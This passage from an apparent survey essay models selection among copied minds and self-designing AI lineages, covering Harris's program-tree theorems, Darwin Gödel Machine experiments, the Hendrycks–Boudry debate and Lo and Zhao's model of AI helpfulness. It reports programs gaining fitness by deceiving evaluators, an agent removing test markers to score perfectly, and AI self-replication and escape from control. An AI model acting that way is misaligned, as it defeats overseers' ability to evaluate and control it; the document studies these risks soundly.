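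Hanson and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Hanson's argument favors a simple, long-range goal over a messy set of habits, but "have as many descendants as possible" is only one such goal. "Gather resources, then make others happy" could guide an agent just as well in a new environment. Hanson therefore needs another reason to expect agents to value descendants for their own sake.

The reply is also limited because it applies to cruel and fanatical plans for the distant future as much as to kind ones, so the final mix of values depends heavily on who competes and how much each starts with. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai worries that if people care too little about the long term at first, more patient AI systems will gain a one-time advantage, and that humanity could lose much of the universe's potential value from that alone. Christiano is particularly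 concerned that people will hand their resources to an AI system that does not share their goals, thinking it a good idea at the time.

The reply also fits designed minds better than ems, because Hanson's ems have human brains with few changes and so would inherit human impatience and limited self-control.

### An example with three lineages

Suppose three lineages of copied minds start with equal populations and equally productive members. Every mind rents its hardware, and each lineage spends whatever money it has left on hardware for the next period. The *enjoyers* spend a tenth of their income on present pleasure. The *replicators* reinvest everything because they want more copies. The *altruists* also reinvest everything, but they plan to use their wealth later to make others happy.

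If each mind earns w times the cost of running it, the replicators and altruists multiply by w each period and the enjoyers by 0.9w. The enjoyers therefore shrink by 10 percent per period relative to each of the other two groups, whatever the wage. The last row of the table shows what happens if the altruists start spending half their income on their cause after period 50.

| Period | Enjoyers | Replicators | Altruists |
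|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 14.8% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

For the first 50 periods, the replicators and altruists grow at indistinguishable rates. Selection removes neither, as Christiano argues. Once the altruists begin to spend, they fall behind much faster than the enjoyers ever do.

The wage does not affect these shares, but it determines whether the enjoyers survive. If wages are 50 percent above the cost of hardware, their population grows by 35 percent per period even as their share shrinks. If wages are only 1 percent above cost, their population falls by about 9 percent per period until they die out. Bostrom distinguishes between these two outcomes but considers both disasters, because even if the enjoyers survive, others take resources that could have supported worthwhile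 lives. In the example, the enjoyers have only their wages. If they owned land or hardware and could protect it, they could live on the rent indefinitely.

### What would break the tie

The altruists' success depends first on when they spend. If competition ends at a known date, they can grow as fast as the replicators until then, and then spend half of all resources on their cause. In the race between galaxies, the expansion of the universe sets such a date, but a crowded economy may never have one. Spending a little at a time only slows the altruists' decline relative to the replicators. If they spent 1 percent of their income on their cause each period, their population would halve relative to the replicators' about every 69 periods.

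Waiting also becomes less rewarding as wages fall. While minds earn more than they cost to run, a lineage that waits will have more to spend later. When wages only cover hardware, waiting preserves the altruists' share but adds nothing, and any money they give away means fewer altruists in the next period. They can give money away without their numbers shrinking only if they also have income from property.

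Bargaining could let the altruists spend earlier. The two lineages might agree to limit their growth and divide the resources, or the altruists might make happy copies of the replicators, which would partly satisfy both. Carlsmith expects such agreements to prevent much of the waste that competition causes, because everyone involved wants to avoid that waste. But some agents might have what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, meaning that they value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. An altruist has little to offer such an agent in return for restraint.

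In *Coming Commitment Conflicts*, Hanson predicts that descendants will form coalitions whose members promote each other's reproduction. Members would have to decide how long to commit, since a coalition that works well now may be a burden when conditions change. They would also need neutral advice, because each member's analysis would tend to favor that member. Hanson proposes that they agree on a numerical measure of their joint reproduction and set up markets where traders bet on how each decision would affect it.

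Altruists could join such a coalition, but their plan to stop reproducing on a set date would make them less attractive partners. They might be tempted to hide it. Deception takes effort and risks discovery, and it may be impossible if auditors can inspect minds directly, as Bostrom suggests. Where partners prefer altruists, replicators would be the ones who have to pretend. This fits Hanson's later view that agents may profess whatever values make a good impression.

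Honesty can also slow growth. Carlsmith mentions that good agents may refuse to lie, steal or use methods that cause suffering, even when these would help them compete. If such scruples made the altruists' growth factor 1 percent lower in each period, their population would fall to a hundredth of the replicators' after about 460 periods. But a reputation for honesty could bring in enough business to make up for the lost growth. Whether honesty helps or hurts growth overall depends on how often lies succeed, which no one can yet measure for minds of this kind.

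The tie between altruists and replicators is most fragile when copying can change their values. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero when two types are equally fit, so their long-run shares depend only on the rates at which each turns into the other. Suppose 1 percent of altruists' copies become replicators each period, and 0.1 percent of replicators' copies become altruists. The altruists' share then settles at about 9 percent, whatever it was at the start. If both rates were 1 percent, it would settle at half.

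Bostrom thinks an upload could avoid simple copying errors by checking that each copy is identical to the original before running it. But an exact copy can still change as it learns, gains new abilities or combines its modules with those of other minds. He suggests that before an upload modifies itself, it could appoint a trusted copy to oversee the changes and reverse any that alter the upload's values in ways it would have rejected beforehand.

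Such checks take resources, and lineages that do not care what their successors value can skip them. Carlsmith lists this as a possible advantage over agents with good values. Replicators that want successors like themselves would not have this advantage, because they have as much reason as altruists to check their copies. If checking takes 1 percent of income, an altruist lineage that checks every copy grows at exactly the same rate as one that skips the checks and loses 1 percent of its copies to other values. Bostrom warns that a society might have to ban all experiments, self-improvement and new forms of organization to prevent every change.

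## AI systems that design their successors

Copied minds can protect their values by checking that each copy is identical to the original. An AI system that designs a better successor cannot rely on this check, because the successor is supposed to be different.

AI systems can already do parts of the work of designing their successors. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test in which an AI system must rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

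In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents rewrite their own code. Each agent was a language model together with the code that determined its tools and working methods. An agent examined its test results, proposed a change and wrote a new version of its code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of software problems, up from 20 percent for the original. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the agents improved only the code around it.

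Harris's model of self-designing programs, the source of some general results in earlier sections, describes what could emerge over many generations if AI systems design their successors.

### Why the model is a tree

Harris assumes that AI systems never return to an earlier design, because they would choose their changes deliberately and keep building on them. Genetic mutations, by contrast, are random and can later be reversed, so a population can settle into a stable mix of types.

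The model is a branching tree of programs. It starts with one program, which has some probability of designing each of several possible successors, and each successor can design others. A program's fitness depends on how much computing power humans allot to its successors. An exact copy counts as a new program with the same fitness, so no program recurs. The population therefore cannot settle into a fixed mix of programs, although its average fitness may settle.

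Fitness can also fall forever. Suppose each program designs a single successor that is 99 percent as fit as itself. Fitness falls to 37 percent of its original value after 100 generations and to about 0.004 percent after 1,000. Selection cannot stop the decline because each generation contains only one kind of program, which makes the selection term of the Price equation zero. Random mutation would sometimes undo a harmful change, but a designer that repeats the same mistake would not.

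Zhang and colleagues tested something close to a single line of descent by letting only the latest working agent modify itself. One bad change made later improvements harder, and the final agent was worse than the one from the main experiment. The main experiment kept an archive of every agent that could still edit code, and any of them could become a parent again. The line that led to its best agent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent.

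### The lineage exponent

A lineage's mean fitness in each generation is the factor by which the lineage grows. Its size after many generations is therefore the product of these factors. Harris defines the lineage exponent as their long-run geometric average:

g = limit of (f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s increases,

where f̄₀ is the fitness of the lineage's founder and f̄₁ is the mean fitness of its immediate successors. If mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4, the exponent is 2. The logarithm of the exponent is the lineage's long-run growth rate.

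A program's exponent can never be higher than that of its ancestors, because its descendants are also theirs, so their lineages grow at least as fast. Suppose 1 percent of a program's successors start a branch that grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, while the others start one that grows by a factor of 1.1. The small branch outgrows the other after about 53 generations and then determines the growth of the whole lineage, so the ancestor's exponent is 1.2. Its successors in the small branch also have an exponent of 1.2, while the rest have an exponent of 1.1.

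The exponent measures a lineage's best long-run prospects. A program's successors can preserve or reduce those prospects but cannot improve them. If all the exponents exist, the lineage of any program with a lower exponent than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

Having the same exponent as a competitor does not guarantee a line's survival. Harris compares a line whose fitness is always 1 with one whose fitness in generation t is t/(t + 1). Both exponents are 1, but the second line's size falls in proportion to 1/t. If the two lines start at equal size in generation 1, the second makes up 1 percent of the population by generation 99.

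Some lineages have no exponent because their average growth rate never settles. Suppose a lineage has fitness 1 for 2 generations, 2 for the next 4, 1 for the next 16, 2 for the next 256 and 1 for the next 65,536, and continues to alternate, with each later period much longer than all earlier ones combined. Its geometric average fitness since the start is about 1.91 after 278 generations and 1.003 after 65,814. If it competed with a lineage that grows steadily by a factor of 1.5 per generation, it would alternate forever between nearly all of the population and almost none of it.

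### A tree in which only one line lasts

In another of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely possible successors, one fitter than the program and one less fit. The size of the change halves each generation. The original program has fitness 1, its successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and fitness always stays between 0 and 2. A string of digits identifies each program, with a 1 for every step up and a 0 for every step down.

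| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 01 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each exponent equals the highest fitness that the program's descendants can approach. Program 10 can never make up for its second step, because all later steps up add at most 0.25 in total.

The lineage that starts with a step down makes up 50 percent of the population in the first generation, then 25, 10 and 4 percent in the next three. Program 10's lineage lasts longer, with 37.5 percent in the second and third generations and 32 percent in the fourth, but it eventually dwindles too. Only programs whose strings are all 1s have descendants that keep a lasting share of the population. No program reaches a fitness of 2, although the all-ones line gets closer every generation.

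A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The original program is less fit than program 10 but has better long-run prospects. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a similar mismatch in practice when they compared several ways of predicting how well an agent's best descendant would perform. Predictions from two existing methods, which judged agents by their own test scores, correlated with the actual results at only 0.27 to 0.44. For a method that combined scores from the agent's descendants, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.78 on two sets of tasks, even though it left out the branch containing the best descendant.

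Wang and colleagues used this method to choose parents and found an agent that solved 56.7 percent of 60 software problems. Zhang and colleagues' method reached 53.3 percent and took more than twice as much computer time. The method Wang and colleagues used relies on results from an agent's descendants, so it cannot identify a promising agent until that agent has some. These experiments cover far too few generations to measure a lineage exponent.

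### Why preserving fitness is not enough

One way to prevent endless decline is for each program to propose itself as one of its successors. Harris considers a more general condition, η-preservation, in which every program has at least a fixed chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter.

Under this condition, the long-run geometric average of mean fitness is at least η × f*, where f* is the highest fitness that programs in the tree can reach or approach. This is because some descendants of a program of fitness f belong to lines in which every program is at least as fit as its parent. This group grows by a factor of at least ηf in every generation, and the population as a whole cannot grow more slowly in the long run. But the floor can be very low. If η is 10 percent, it is only a tenth of f*.

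Mean fitness may still never settle. In Harris's example, a main line of programs has fitness 1. With η set to 50 percent, half of the successors of each program in this line continue it and half leave it. Those that leave in one generation have fitness 0, those that leave in the next have fitness of, say, 0.5, and this pattern repeats. When a program has fitness 0.5, half of its successors also have fitness 0.5 and the other half have fitness 0.

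Every program in this tree has a 50% chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, but the population's mean fitness eventually alternates between 0.40 and 0.625 forever. This happens because programs keep leaving the main line, and those that leave are useless in one generation and moderately fit in the next. The geometric mean of the two values is 0.5, which equals the lower bound.

### Locked copies

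Harris proves a stronger result under the η-locking condition, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η of leaving a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has a finite upper limit, mean fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

Suppose f* is 2 and at least 10 percent of each program's successors are locked copies. Call locked programs with fitness above 1.9 the top group. The rest of the population grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Programs with fitness up to 1.9 cannot exceed this rate. An unlocked program with higher fitness adds at least 10 percent of its successors to the top group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 successors to the rest.

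Because programs can get arbitrarily close to a fitness of 2, some locked line in the top group will have a fitness of, say, 1.95. It grows by that factor every generation and eventually outnumbers all the programs outside the group. If those programs outnumbered it 99 to 1 at first, it would outnumber them by the same ratio within about 350 generations. The same reasoning applies to any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so the population's fitness must approach 2.

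The theorem does not cover how long a program with a fitness of 1.95 takes to first appear, which might require a long series of unlikely designs. The model also fixes each program's fitness, so it leaves out changes in what humans reward. After such a change, a population almost entirely of locked copies would have few programs that could adapt.

Even when fitness converges, the mix of lineages may keep changing. Harris notes that two lineages could keep overtaking each other if one's fitness rises when the other's falls. A forecaster could then predict how fit the programs would be but not which design they would have inherited.

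### Fitness without a limit

The proof fails if fitness can increase without limit, because a new program may be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the locked copies made so far. If most of those successors are useless, most of the population will be useless too.

For example, suppose each program in a line is a thousand times as fit as the one before it. Of its successors, 10 percent are locked copies, 5 percent continue the line, and 85 percent have fitness 0. For every 1,000 successors of the newest program, there are only about 2 older locked copies. So about 85 percent of the population has fitness 0 in every generation, even though mean fitness grows without limit.

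Harris proves that under locking, if fitness is unbounded, the population's mean fitness will at some point reach any given level. It is not known whether mean fitness can also keep falling back to low levels. Fitness could not keep increasing by a factor of a thousand forever, but while such gains lasted, most of the population would be useless.

### Capability and deception

High fitness helps humans only if the fittest programs are also useful. Harris shows that if programs' average usefulness changes smoothly with their fitness and stays within finite limits, the usefulness humans can expect converges to its value at f*. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, this result would no longer hold, because even a tiny share of such programs could outweigh the benefits of all the others.

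Programs might also gain fitness by misleading the people who evaluate them. Harris models fitness as the sum of contributions from real capability and deception. Programs inherit the two separately, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values.

When total fitness is the sum of contributions from capability and deception, a population near the maximum total must be near the limit of both. If capability can contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.5, the highest total fitness is 2. If mean fitness reaches 1.98, deception must contribute at least 0.48 on average, because capability cannot contribute more than 1.5.

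This result depends heavily on the assumption that a program can reach the maximum of both traits. If deceiving evaluators used up resources a program needed for real work, no program could reach both maximums, and selection would favor the combination with the highest total, which might involve a little deception or a lot.

Harris suggests replacing human judgment with automated tests, which would remove the advantage programs gain by deceiving people. Programs could still exploit weaknesses in the tests. Lo and Zhao describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use.

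The model also leaves out much of what real AI systems might do. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions, or respond to what humans and other programs do, and they cannot merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends Zhang and colleagues' work, already departs from these assumptions. Its agents can see the entire archive of earlier agents and their results when they propose changes, and they can rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. Such an agent could borrow an idea from a failed branch, which Harris's tree does not allow.

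### How much faster is directed adaptation?

Harris's theorems describe the long run but give no timescale. Lo and Zhao compare the speed of three kinds of adaptation, using the two-action model in which a lineage grows fastest by matching the odds. They suppose that action *a*'s chance of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already chooses *a* 60 percent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40 percent.

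In Darwinian adaptation, individuals don't change their inherited behavior, so the population adapts only as a rare, better-adapted lineage spreads. In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each generation. In agent-directed adaptation, the agent also searches before learning by trying one or more variants of its behavior, and an evaluator keeps the best.

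The table assumes that learning closes 10 percent of the gap per generation and that the agent tries one variant, which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. Lo and Zhao measure progress by the decline in lost growth, which equals relative entropy.

| Kind of adaptation | What sets its long-run speed | Rate at which lost growth declines | Generations to remove 99% of lost growth |
|---|---|---|---|
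| Darwinian | The better lineage's growth advantage | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The fraction of the gap that learning closes | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Learning plus the gain from search | 0.82 | 6.2 |

If Δ is the better lineage's advantage in log growth and λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes, the Darwinian rate is 2Δ and the Lamarckian rate is −2 ln(1 − λ). The factor of 2 arises because lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the mismatch. Search adds twice the average amount by which the best variant reduces the logarithm of the gap.

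The difference between 145 and 22 generations is much larger than the difference in rates alone would produce, because Darwinian adaptation also requires a rare lineage to become common. If this lineage were ten times rarer, that would take about 28 more generations. The other two processes hardly depend on how common the lineage is, because the other lineages can improve too.

In this example, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8 percent of the gap each generation. If it closed only 1 percent, Lamarckian adaptation would take 223 generations, longer than selection alone, because the better lineage loses its advantage and spreads more slowly as the maladapted lineage improves.

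Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. Five variants reduce the time from 6.2 to 4.1 generations, and twenty reduce it to only about 3.7, because no variant can close more than half the gap. An agent that wants to save resources should therefore try fewer variants on harder problems, where even the best variant makes little progress. If each variant uses a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, the best number of variants is nine when a variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close half, and three when it can close a fifth.

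These numbers assume that every variant improves the system and that only the size of the improvement is random. Real design changes often make a system worse, as the setbacks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment show, so the advantage of search could be smaller.

### Searching for the wrong thing

The evaluator in this model can be wrong. Suppose it prefers variants that choose action a close to 50 percent of the time, although 60 percent is best. Learning also moves behavior toward 50 percent. The agent approaches this target at a rate of 0.82, as fast as it would have approached the correct one. With more variants, the rate can rise to almost 1.6, so the agent reaches the wrong behavior sooner.

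The agent improves at first, as its behavior moves from 40 to 50 percent and its lost growth falls from 0.081 to about 0.020 per generation. After that, its score can keep rising as it gets closer to the target, but its lost growth stays near 0.020. With a worse target of 30 percent, lost growth would rise to 0.19 while the evaluator's scores showed steady progress.

Selection can correct the population because it depends on actual growth, not on the evaluator's opinion. The lineage that chooses *a* 60 percent of the time still has an advantage, so it eventually takes over, but at a rate of only 0.04, about a twentieth of the rate at which the agent approaches the wrong target. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the correct lineage would need about 450 generations to reach half the population. A smaller error in the target would do less harm but take even longer to correct.

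The correction also requires a lineage that already behaves correctly and does not follow the flawed evaluator. If every system followed it, selection would have no better lineage to favor.

Lo and Zhao keep the evaluator's error the same in every generation. If each system also helped to evaluate its successors, errors could grow. The Decoder reports that Anthropic raises this possibility in a scenario where AI systems fully take over their own development. Misalignment that is rare at first could then become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people can no longer control the systems.

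## AI systems whose reproduction depends on humans

Even AI systems that design their own successors need chips, electricity and repairs, and so far people supply most of these. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that such dependence would lead machines to treat people kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns his suggestion into a mathematical model and finds that dependence can make selection favor helpful behavior, but only under conditions that selection may remove.

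### Selfish or domesticated?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition between companies and between countries may do more than designers' intentions to determine which AI systems survive, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Hendrycks therefore concluded that the most influential AI systems would probably pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

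Hendrycks imagines companies handing more and more decisions to AI agents and, after months without errors, no longer checking their work. Some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others only tell them not to get caught. Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they generally do better, and other companies copy them. A developer that builds a considerate AI system cannot prevent this, because less considerate systems from other developers will outcompete it.

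In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeders killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds became docile as a result. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. Developers decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so AI is still domesticated.

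Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

They doubt that market competition has the same effect. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and accidents are expensive. But airline passengers share the risks of the flights they choose. An AI agent that breaks the law without getting caught may harm strangers while making money for its owner, so customers' preferences would do less to protect those strangers.

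Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". In its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They worry that even breeding could fail, because AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might make AI systems harder to control, unlike the traits farmers select for in cows, such as the taste of milk.

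Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. The example is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves, while developers now select agents for their skill at writing software and operating computers, and those skills would also help an agent escape. Boudry has a better answer to the worry that anyone can copy and modify a publicly available model. Thousands of farmers with different preferences bred medieval crops, and selection by many breeders is still not blind. Having many breeders may even make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous trait.

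In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, and that behavioral tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders selected animals by visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But breeders could learn from their failures, since one vicious dog harms few people.

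Both sides think blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close such selection is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases suggest that AI systems could escape human control, but selection would also require the copies to vary and compete over many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when an AI deployment can evolve.

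### A model of help and restoration

Lo and Zhao study a situation between domestication and ferality, in which humans affect how fast AI systems reproduce but do not fully control it. They define an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage consists of instances that share an inherited policy, such as a family of models. One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which takes about three months to a year.

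Each instance either helps humans or is self-directed, meaning that it uses all its resources to replicate. Helping takes up a fraction *c* of an instance's resources. The lineage's heritable trait is *f*, the share of its instances that help.

Selection favors helping people only if people give better treatment to the instances that help than to those that do not. Otherwise, a lineage that makes people better off gains no advantage over its competitors. If its help leads people to build more data centers, for example, all lineages can use them, including those that never helped, but the helpful lineage alone bears the burden of helping.

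Lo and Zhao focus on human help after a shared failure, such as a flaw in a model's weights or a loss of power. In each generation, a failure affects all instances with probability *p*. Humans then restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. A lineage may also be able to restore itself.

Let *H* be the number of instances in the next generation that result from humans restoring one instance, and *A* the number per instance that the lineage can restore without humans. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance has *m* successors and a helpful one has *m*(1 − *c*). The lineage's average log growth per generation is

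p ln[fsH + (1 − f)(1 − s)H + A] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)].

The first term covers generations with a failure and the second covers normal ones. As in the Brennan–Lo model of shared risk, a lineage can grow fastest by mixing two behaviors. Helping slows growth a little in normal generations but prevents a much larger loss when a failure occurs.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures occur in 5 percent of generations, helping uses 10 percent of an instance's resources, and *m* is 2. Human targeting is perfect, *H* is 1, and lineages cannot restore themselves. The table gives the results for different values of *f*.

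| Share of instances that help | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in a failure | Average log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | extinction |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.534 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.565 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 0.570 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.558 |

The best share of helpful instances is *p*/*c*, or 50 percent. A completely self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure destroys it. The differences among the more helpful lineages are small. Competing against a lineage in which all instances help, one in which half of them help would need on average about 550 generations, or between about 140 and 550 years, to go from 1 to 99 percent of the population.

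### The two thresholds

If humans make mistakes or lineages can restore themselves, the best share of helpful instances falls to

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1),

or to zero if this is negative. The second term reflects human help that goes to self-directed instances by mistake. The third reflects the lineage's ability to recover without human help. The next table keeps the chance of failure at 5 percent and the cost of helping at 10 percent.

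| Accuracy of human targeting | Helpful share if A = 0 | Helpful share if A is a fifth of H | Value of A/H at which helping disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | already absent |

Selection favors some helping only if targeting accuracy is above

[(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p],

which is about 74 percent in this example when lineages cannot restore themselves. For a given accuracy, the ratio *A*/*H* must also stay below

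(2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

With perfect targeting, this limit is 0.53, so helping disappears well before AI systems can restore themselves as well as humans can. Both conditions become stricter as failures become rarer, so selection is less likely to favor helping in more reliable AI systems. If failures occurred in only 2 percent of generations, accuracy would have to exceed 86 percent, and the limit on *A*/*H* would fall to 0.20 even with perfect targeting.

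People could also reward helpful instances in normal times, for example with extra computing power. If the reward is a fraction *B* of an instance's normal output, selection favors a fully helpful lineage whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. With 90 percent accuracy and a 10 percent cost of helping, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough, however rare failures are. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, which holds that selection favors helping a relative if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Accurate targeting corresponds to relatedness in this comparison.

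The formula for *f*\* assumes that instances act independently. If all instances of a lineage make the same choice in each generation, the lineage cannot mix the two behaviors, and selection favors either full helpfulness or none. In the example with perfect targeting, helping then disappears once *A* exceeds about 16 percent of *H*, instead of 53 percent. This could matter in practice, since copies of the same model may often behave alike.

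### How selection can remove the conditions

The first threat is that lineages may spend resources on restoring themselves. In the original example, an instance that gives up 10 percent of its resources to help people gains one successor when a failure occurs, a return of 10 for each unit spent. If self-restoration brings a return above 10, selection abruptly shifts to favor lineages that invest only in restoring themselves. A lineage that helped half the time gave up 5 percent of its resources overall. The lineage that outcompetes it also gives up 5 percent, but spends it on self-restoration, so people no longer benefit.

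Lineages can also become less dependent without any new technology, because a growing AI population has to share the help that humans can provide. Suppose humans can restore up to a million instances after a failure, targeting is perfect, and *A* is fixed at 0.1. With a million instances, *H* is 1, and selection favors helping about 40 percent of the time. With three million, *H* is a third, and selection favors helping about 22 percent of the time. That figure reaches zero at about 5.3 million instances, a size that an AI population starting at a million would pass after three normal generations.

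A later failure could shrink the population and make helping worthwhile again. But if self-directed lineages can grow in the long run without human help, as in this example, the population eventually stays so large that helping does not return. Dilution matters less when one repair serves everyone, as a software patch can. Lo and Zhao assume this kind of shared repair elsewhere in their analysis.

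Targeting, which means evaluating AI systems and directing help to the right ones, can disappear too. It takes effort, but people who don't do it may benefit just as much from helpful AI. In that case targeting is a public good, and people who skip it have slightly higher fitness. Lo and Zhao show that selection among humans then eliminates it.

Targeting can survive if those who do it receive enough of the benefit themselves, but only if enough people take part. Suppose some people target perfectly and the rest help at random, with the other numbers as in the original example. Then selection favors any helping only if at least 49 percent of people target.

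Suppose also that a fully helpful AI population would raise the growth rate of people who target by two percentage points more than other people's, and that targeting itself lowers their growth rate by half a point. Targeting then gives a net advantage only if at least a quarter of AI instances help, which requires about 66 percent of people to target. Targeting spreads to everyone if the share of people who target is above that level and dies out if it is below. The critical share falls as AI becomes more abundant, because its help then affects people's lives more.

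This part of the model treats targeting as a heritable human trait, so the change would take many human generations. Companies and governments can much more quickly change how they evaluate AI. They may still face the same temptation, because a company that evaluates AI carefully pays for work that can benefit its competitors.

### Helpfulness that lasts and helpfulness that is enough

AI systems may remain helpful long after selection stops favoring helpfulness. While humans control which systems to deploy, they can make helpfulness common even if it would not survive without that control. Imperfect evaluation can also reward systems that only appear to comply, much as deception can raise fitness in Harris's model.

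If human control ends and people then help at random, helpful lineages gradually lose ground. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5 percent per AI generation, failures are rare, and there are 50 AI generations in each human generation. Within one human generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 percent of its starting value.

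Helpfulness can decline much more slowly when humans continue to target their help. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations that were initially very helpful. During the first human generation after control ended, an average of at least 87 percent of instances still helped, although the long-run shares were 48, 38 and 20 percent. Typical times to approach these levels ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. An AI population's early behavior could therefore be a poor guide to what selection will eventually produce.

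Even lasting helpfulness may not be enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao model human population growth as

human growth without AI + exposure × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm].

Exposure rises with the number of AI instances per human. If it can rise without limit, the share of instances that must help for humans to keep growing is

harm / (benefit + harm).

If helping does twice as much good as self-directed behavior does harm, at least a third of instances must help for the good to at least equal the harm. In the second table, 90 percent accuracy and self-restoration at a fifth of human capacity give a helpful share of 14 percent. Selection would maintain this share indefinitely, but it is below the required third. The AI population in this example could grow without human help, so it would keep growing relative to the human population, which would eventually shrink toward zero.

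The requirements for survival are therefore stricter than the requirements for some instances to help. With perfect targeting, some instances keep helping until *A* reaches 53 percent of *H*, but enough help for survival only while *A* is below about 18 percent of *H*. If lineages cannot restore themselves at all, accuracy must exceed 74 percent for any of them to help and about 87 percent for a third of them to help.

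The size of the human population can also affect how much help humans can give AI systems. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, a growing human population has more capacity to restore AI systems, which makes helping humans more valuable and supports further human growth. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. At high exposure, at least 32 percent of AI instances had to help for the human population to keep growing. Two runs began with the same conditions. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed the AI population's growth, and the human population grew enough for the helpful share to pass 32 percent. In the other, only one failure occurred, the AI population grew faster, and the human population eventually declined. The helpful share passed 32 percent within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs.

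Humans are safer if AI lineages depend entirely on humans to restore them. As the human population falls, fewer AI instances recover from each failure, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that the AI population cannot drive the human population to zero in this case, even if too few AI instances help humans for the human population to keep growing. Both populations may instead repeatedly decline and recover. Butler's idea is therefore partly right in this model, because complete dependence protects humans from extinction whether or not AI systems treat them well.

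### How much weight the model can bear

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameters to see how often selection would favor enough helping. The chance of failure ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, the cost of helping from 2 to 50 percent, and the share of instances that had to help from 10 to 90 percent. Even when lineages could not restore themselves, selection favored some helping in only 7.9 percent of the combinations and enough helping in 2.4 percent. A reward worth 20 percent of normal output raised the share with enough helping to 36.4 percent. When lineages could restore themselves at a tenth of human capacity and received no reward, selection favored no helping in 95 percent of the combinations.

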